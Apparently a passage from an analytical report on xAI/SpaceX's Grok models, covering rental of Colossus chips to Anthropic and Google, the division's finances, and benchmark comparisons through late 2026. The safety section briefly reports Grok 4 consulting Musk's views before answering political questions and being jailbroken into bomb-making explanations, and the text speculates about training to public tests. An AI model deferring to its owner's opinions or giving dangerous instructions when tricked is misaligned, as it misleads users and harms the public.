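In May 2026 Anthropic, which Musk had named as the leader in AI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The prospectus gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes its clause allowing either side to leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares those terms with the newer ones in Anthropic's own prospectus from October. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December. The agreements still include the 90-day exit, but neither side can use it until January 2027 under one and March under the other. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the total as up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

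Google, whose dominance Musk founded OpenAI to prevent, is also renting his chips. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Reflection AI, a start-up, pays $150 million a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft over the summer.

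These contracts allow a rough estimate of how many chips remain for Grok. In June Anthropic was renting about 325,000 chips, some 225,000 of them at Colossus 1, which leaves about 100,000 at Colossus 2. Google's contract covers about 110,000 chips at roughly $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, Reflection AI's payments would cover another 18,000. The clusters in the prospectus add up to about 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, while Cleanview estimates 550,000. That would leave SpaceX with 210,000 to 320,000 chips, or roughly half of Colossus 2. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, similarly estimated that about 40 per cent of the site was leased before the Reflection AI deal.

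Anthropic's October expansion could use up most of the remaining chips. The extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 more chips at Google's price, leaving SpaceX with somewhere between none and 100,000. That estimate is probably too low, because SpaceX has been buying chips all year and may have added many since June. Part of the increase may also be a higher price for chips Anthropic already had. Still, Grok probably gets well under half of Colossus 2 until the third building opens, and it shares that with Cursor. SpaceX also needs some of those chips to serve Grok's users, which leaves fewer to train the next model.

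### Is the rent paying for the race?

SpaceX's AI division, which also contains the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. It spent a further $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital investment. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $15.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Rental income then began to arrive. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the AI division's revenue nearly tripled in the third quarter, to $7.56 billion. *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the division made an operating profit of $431 million, after losing $1.26 billion the quarter before. SpaceX as a whole invested $19.6 billion that quarter, so the AI division's earnings fell far short of paying for the expansion.

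Most of the improvement came from one customer. SpaceX's quarterly report attributes about $5 billion of revenue to a "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If that is right, a competitor supplied two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. Without that revenue and with the same costs, the division would have lost about $4.6 billion.

Musk's supporters can see the rental deal with Anthropic as a clever way to finance the race to AGI. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the $35.8 billion that Epoch estimates Colossus 2 cost to build. SpaceX could use the money to buy more chips than it could otherwise afford, then take back the rented ones when it needs them for a big training run. Musk wrote in May that the deal's short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", which fits this plan.

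The less flattering explanation is that xAI couldn't make good use of Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Colossus 1 has at least three types of chip. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so the slowest chips and connections hold up the rest. Answering customers' questions is much less affected, because each question needs only a few chips. Colossus 1 could therefore be awkward for training Grok and still be worth renting to Anthropic.

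Technical trouble can explain why SpaceX leased out Colossus 1, but not why it also rented newer chips at Colossus 2 to Google and then leased far more capacity to Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that the tenants can earn more from the chips than SpaceX can with Grok. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue, a little over two dollars for every dollar of the $5.6 billion it spent on compute. SpaceX's whole AI division had $2.56 billion in revenue that quarter, some of which was already rent.

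Renting out chips is good business, but it fits poorly with trying to win a race that Musk expects to end within about two years. Anthropic can use the chips immediately, while xAI has to wait for SpaceX to spend the rent on new chips, buildings and power. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as the contracts allow, it could have the machines back by the end of May 2027, still in time for Musk's latest date for AGI. But it would then lose its largest source of AI revenue just as it had to pay for the new buildings. SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, but if it did, Grok still wouldn't get the chips.

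## How good are the Grok models next to their rivals?

In July 2025 Grok was arguably the best AI model available to the public. In August 2026 it came within two points of the lead on a respected independent index. By November it was far behind, and Musk said its next version would not match an Anthropic model that isn't the company's best.

Developers choose which test results to publish, which settings to use and which rivals to include, and they may have trained their models on material similar to the test questions. Independent testers give every model the same tasks under the same conditions, and the most careful ones keep their questions secret.

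### Grok 4 takes the lead

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world". His main evidence was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent on its own and 38.6 per cent with tools such as web search. With tools, Google's Gemini scored 26.9 per cent and OpenAI's o3 24.9 per cent. A $300-a-month version, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 44.4 per cent, but it uses several AI agents that work on each question and compare results, which gave it an advantage over rivals using a single agent.

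xAI had run these tests itself, and its results were not yet on the exam's public leaderboard. Scientific American also cited a play-money betting market that gave Grok 4 a 1 per cent chance of entering the leaderboard at 45 per cent or more within a month. That sounds like a damning vote of no confidence, but xAI had only claimed 44.4.

ARC-AGI-2 was better evidence. Its visual puzzles require a model to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, so memorised facts help very little. Grok 4 scored 15.9 per cent, nearly double the next-best model's score. Greg Kamradt, who runs the foundation behind the test, said his staff had confirmed the result on puzzles xAI had never seen. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, also ranked Grok 4 first, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Musk's boast was therefore roughly right at the time, at least for reasoning,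 though users were already complaining that Grok 4 made simple coding mistakes.

### The rebuild

The lead did not last. In early June 2026, two companies each had a model that scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 38.

Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time" and that Grok was behind in coding. By then, more than half of his eleven co-founders had left. His most expensive remedy was Cursor, which SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion. Cursor makes an AI code editor, so it has data on which suggestions professional programmers accept and reject. That data is presumably very useful for training a coding model.

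Peers reports in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that SpaceX and Cursor jointly introduced Grok 4.5 in July. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Musk called it "an Opus-class model" and judged it roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had already replaced. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Grok 4.5 scored 64.7 per cent against 80.4 for Fable 5.

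Grok 4.5 was cheaper than its rivals, though. Axios' *Scoop* gives its price as $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. It also needed fewer tokens. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, it cost about $2.50 per task, while Fable 5 cost $11.80.

It was also more prone to making things up than Grok 4.3, although Musk was promoting it as "maximally truth-seeking". On a test of factual knowledge, it got 52 per cent of the questions right, up from 35 per cent. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one 54 per cent of the time instead of admitting ignorance, up from 25 per cent. Overall, it answered about 26 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4.3.

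Grok 4.5 held fourth place for about two days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) records that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 57. Grok's performance had not declined, but newer models had pushed it down to about seventh within eight days.

### Two points from the top

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) claimed "frontier intelligence" and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on ten measures, including these six:

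| Test | What it covers | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects (a rating, not a percentage) | 1577 | 1502 | 1574 |
| Harvey LAB | Legal work | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | Coding | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
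| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Computer work through typed commands | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

The claim that Grok was about level with its rivals was fair. Artificial Analysis (2026) independently gave Grok 4.6 the same 61 points and agreed that it had joined the frontier. A week later Musk shared a post showing Grok tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's separate index of agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task with many steps. But SpaceXAI's comparison left out Claude Opus 5, which led the main index with 63 points. Grok was also weaker on two of the software tests, where the remaining problems were hardest.

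Later in August, Musk announced that Grok 4.6 had come first on CursorBench, with 70.8 per cent against 70.5 for Fable 5. The lead is tiny, and the test comes from Cursor, the company SpaceX was buying. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reports a more impressive difference in cost, with Fable 5 costing $17.32 per task for practically the same score.

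### How two points became 27

In August, Musk predicted that the next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models" after extra training on SpaceX data, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A week before the September launch, he said it was about as good as Opus 5, which had been on sale since at least mid-August, but not as good as the newer Opus 5.1. His revised estimate appears in IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

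The company again published favourable results. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 easily beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design but lost to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

The independent results are much worse. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index, dropping some older tests and adding harder ones. For the first time, most of the index depends on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Grok 4.7 scores 35 on the new version and Grok 4.6 scores 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That put Grok 4.7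 about 27 points behind second place. Moonshot's previous model had been slightly behind Grok in August, but its newest one scored 46.

Grok 4.6's results looked worse in November than in August, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released better models and partly because the tests had changed. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* lists a score of 88 per cent on an older version of Terminal-Bench but only 17 per cent on a newer, harder one. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, so the lower results do not show that the model became less capable. On a set of 70 scientific research tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 2.9 per cent, or about two tasks.

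The old tests had probably become too easy to separate the best models from the good ones. The gap between the leader and the best model with freely downloadable weights also grew, from 3 points to 12, when the index changed. If so, Grok was already further behind in August than its two-point gap suggested. SpaceXAI may also have trained Grok to pass the public tests to some extent, but that is a less likely explanation, because Grok 4.6 also did very well in August on AA-Briefcase, which was private.

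Grok has lost its price advantage too. Its price per token hasn't changed, but the new tasks are longer, and each one costs $7.77 with Grok 4.7 at its highest setting. In November, every model that no competitor beat on both score and cost came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, partly because OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points. Grok is no longer particularly fast either. Artificial Analysis rates Grok 4.6 slower than average for its price class.

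Epoch AI's ranking supports this. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including these two, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

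### Waiting for Grok 5

Musk first promised Grok 5 for 2025 and then for early 2026. He has said that it will have 6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that a 10-trillion-parameter model is also in training. The new model would then have four times as many parameters as Grok 4.5, which has 1.5 trillion. If the training data grows in proportion, training Grok 5 would take about sixteen times as much computing. SpaceX would need that extra computing while it is renting many of its chips to Anthropic and Google.

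Even the intermediate versions are late. In September Musk said that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week. On 10 November he said it had only just entered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The September promise may have covered only the first stage of training, but eight weeks is still a long gap. Schock (2026) reports in *Grok 4.8* that Musk then spoke of a limited release in mid-November, followed by one or two weeks of polishing. In early December fans were searching a teaser image for a launch date, and the model still wasn't generally available.

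Musk blames part of the delay on a rewrite of the company's software. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), engineers replaced two widely used packages, JAX and SGLang, with their own systems in C and C++, languages that give programmers close control of the hardware. They also revised the example answers used to fine-tune the model. The rewrite could get more work out of each chip, but so far it has mostly caused delays.

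Asked on 10 November how Grok 4.8 would compare with Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, the day before.

His September remarks also imply a lag of several months. He said that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra, which was already available, or Anthropic's Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything. Grok 4.8 is not out yet, so Grok 4.9 will probably not arrive before 2027. OpenAI has already improved on GPT-6 Astra by five points.

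When asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, Musk replied that it would be Grok 5. This prediction deserves less trust than his admissions, because he has a commercial reason to promise that the Grok model after next will win but none to praise Anthropic's model over his own. He also made much the same promise about Grok 4.7.

### Safety and documentation

Reviewers have mostly judged Grok's safety harshly. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes a model that looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, and cites a report that it lacked conventional guardrails. Scientific American noted that hackers had tricked it into explaining how to make bombs. SpaceXAI says it has since improved its safeguards, and that Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of blocking dangerous requests, one for biology and one for hacking. Such claims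 are hard to assess from the company's documentation. The announcement of Grok 4.6 promises the company's "widest-ever suite" of safety tests before release but gives no results from them, although it lists ten capability scores.

### Could Grok catch up?

The case for a comeback rests mainly on Grok's progress in the summer of 2026. Grok gained 23 points on the old index between versions 4.3 and 4.6, and the last two releases were five weeks apart. Rankings can also change quickly. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI companies, three places below SpaceXAI, and ten weeks later Google had one of the three best models. SpaceXAI has a huge data centre, a rich parent company and, in Cursor, a coding business that many professionals use.

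But catching up is easier than taking the lead, because a follower can copy methods that others have already shown to work. Google also had more computing power to recover with than SpaceXAI did. In the eleven weeks after Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI released no new flagship model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all improved theirs.

Musk's supporters also point to data that no competitor has: posts on X, driving video from Tesla and engineering records from SpaceX. The engineering records may have helped with specialised work such as chip design, where Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1, but they did not make Grok 4.7 the best model overall, as Musk had predicted it would be. Driving video should help more with robots than with office work, and xAI already had access to X's posts when it fell behind.

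Comparing only the models on sale probably makes SpaceXAI look stronger against its rivals than it is. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had more capable unreleased models, some of which they considered too sensitive to release. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he would not say Musk's company or Meta had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceXAI also has an unreleased model, Grok 4.8, but Musk himself has said it is worse than one Anthropic already sells.
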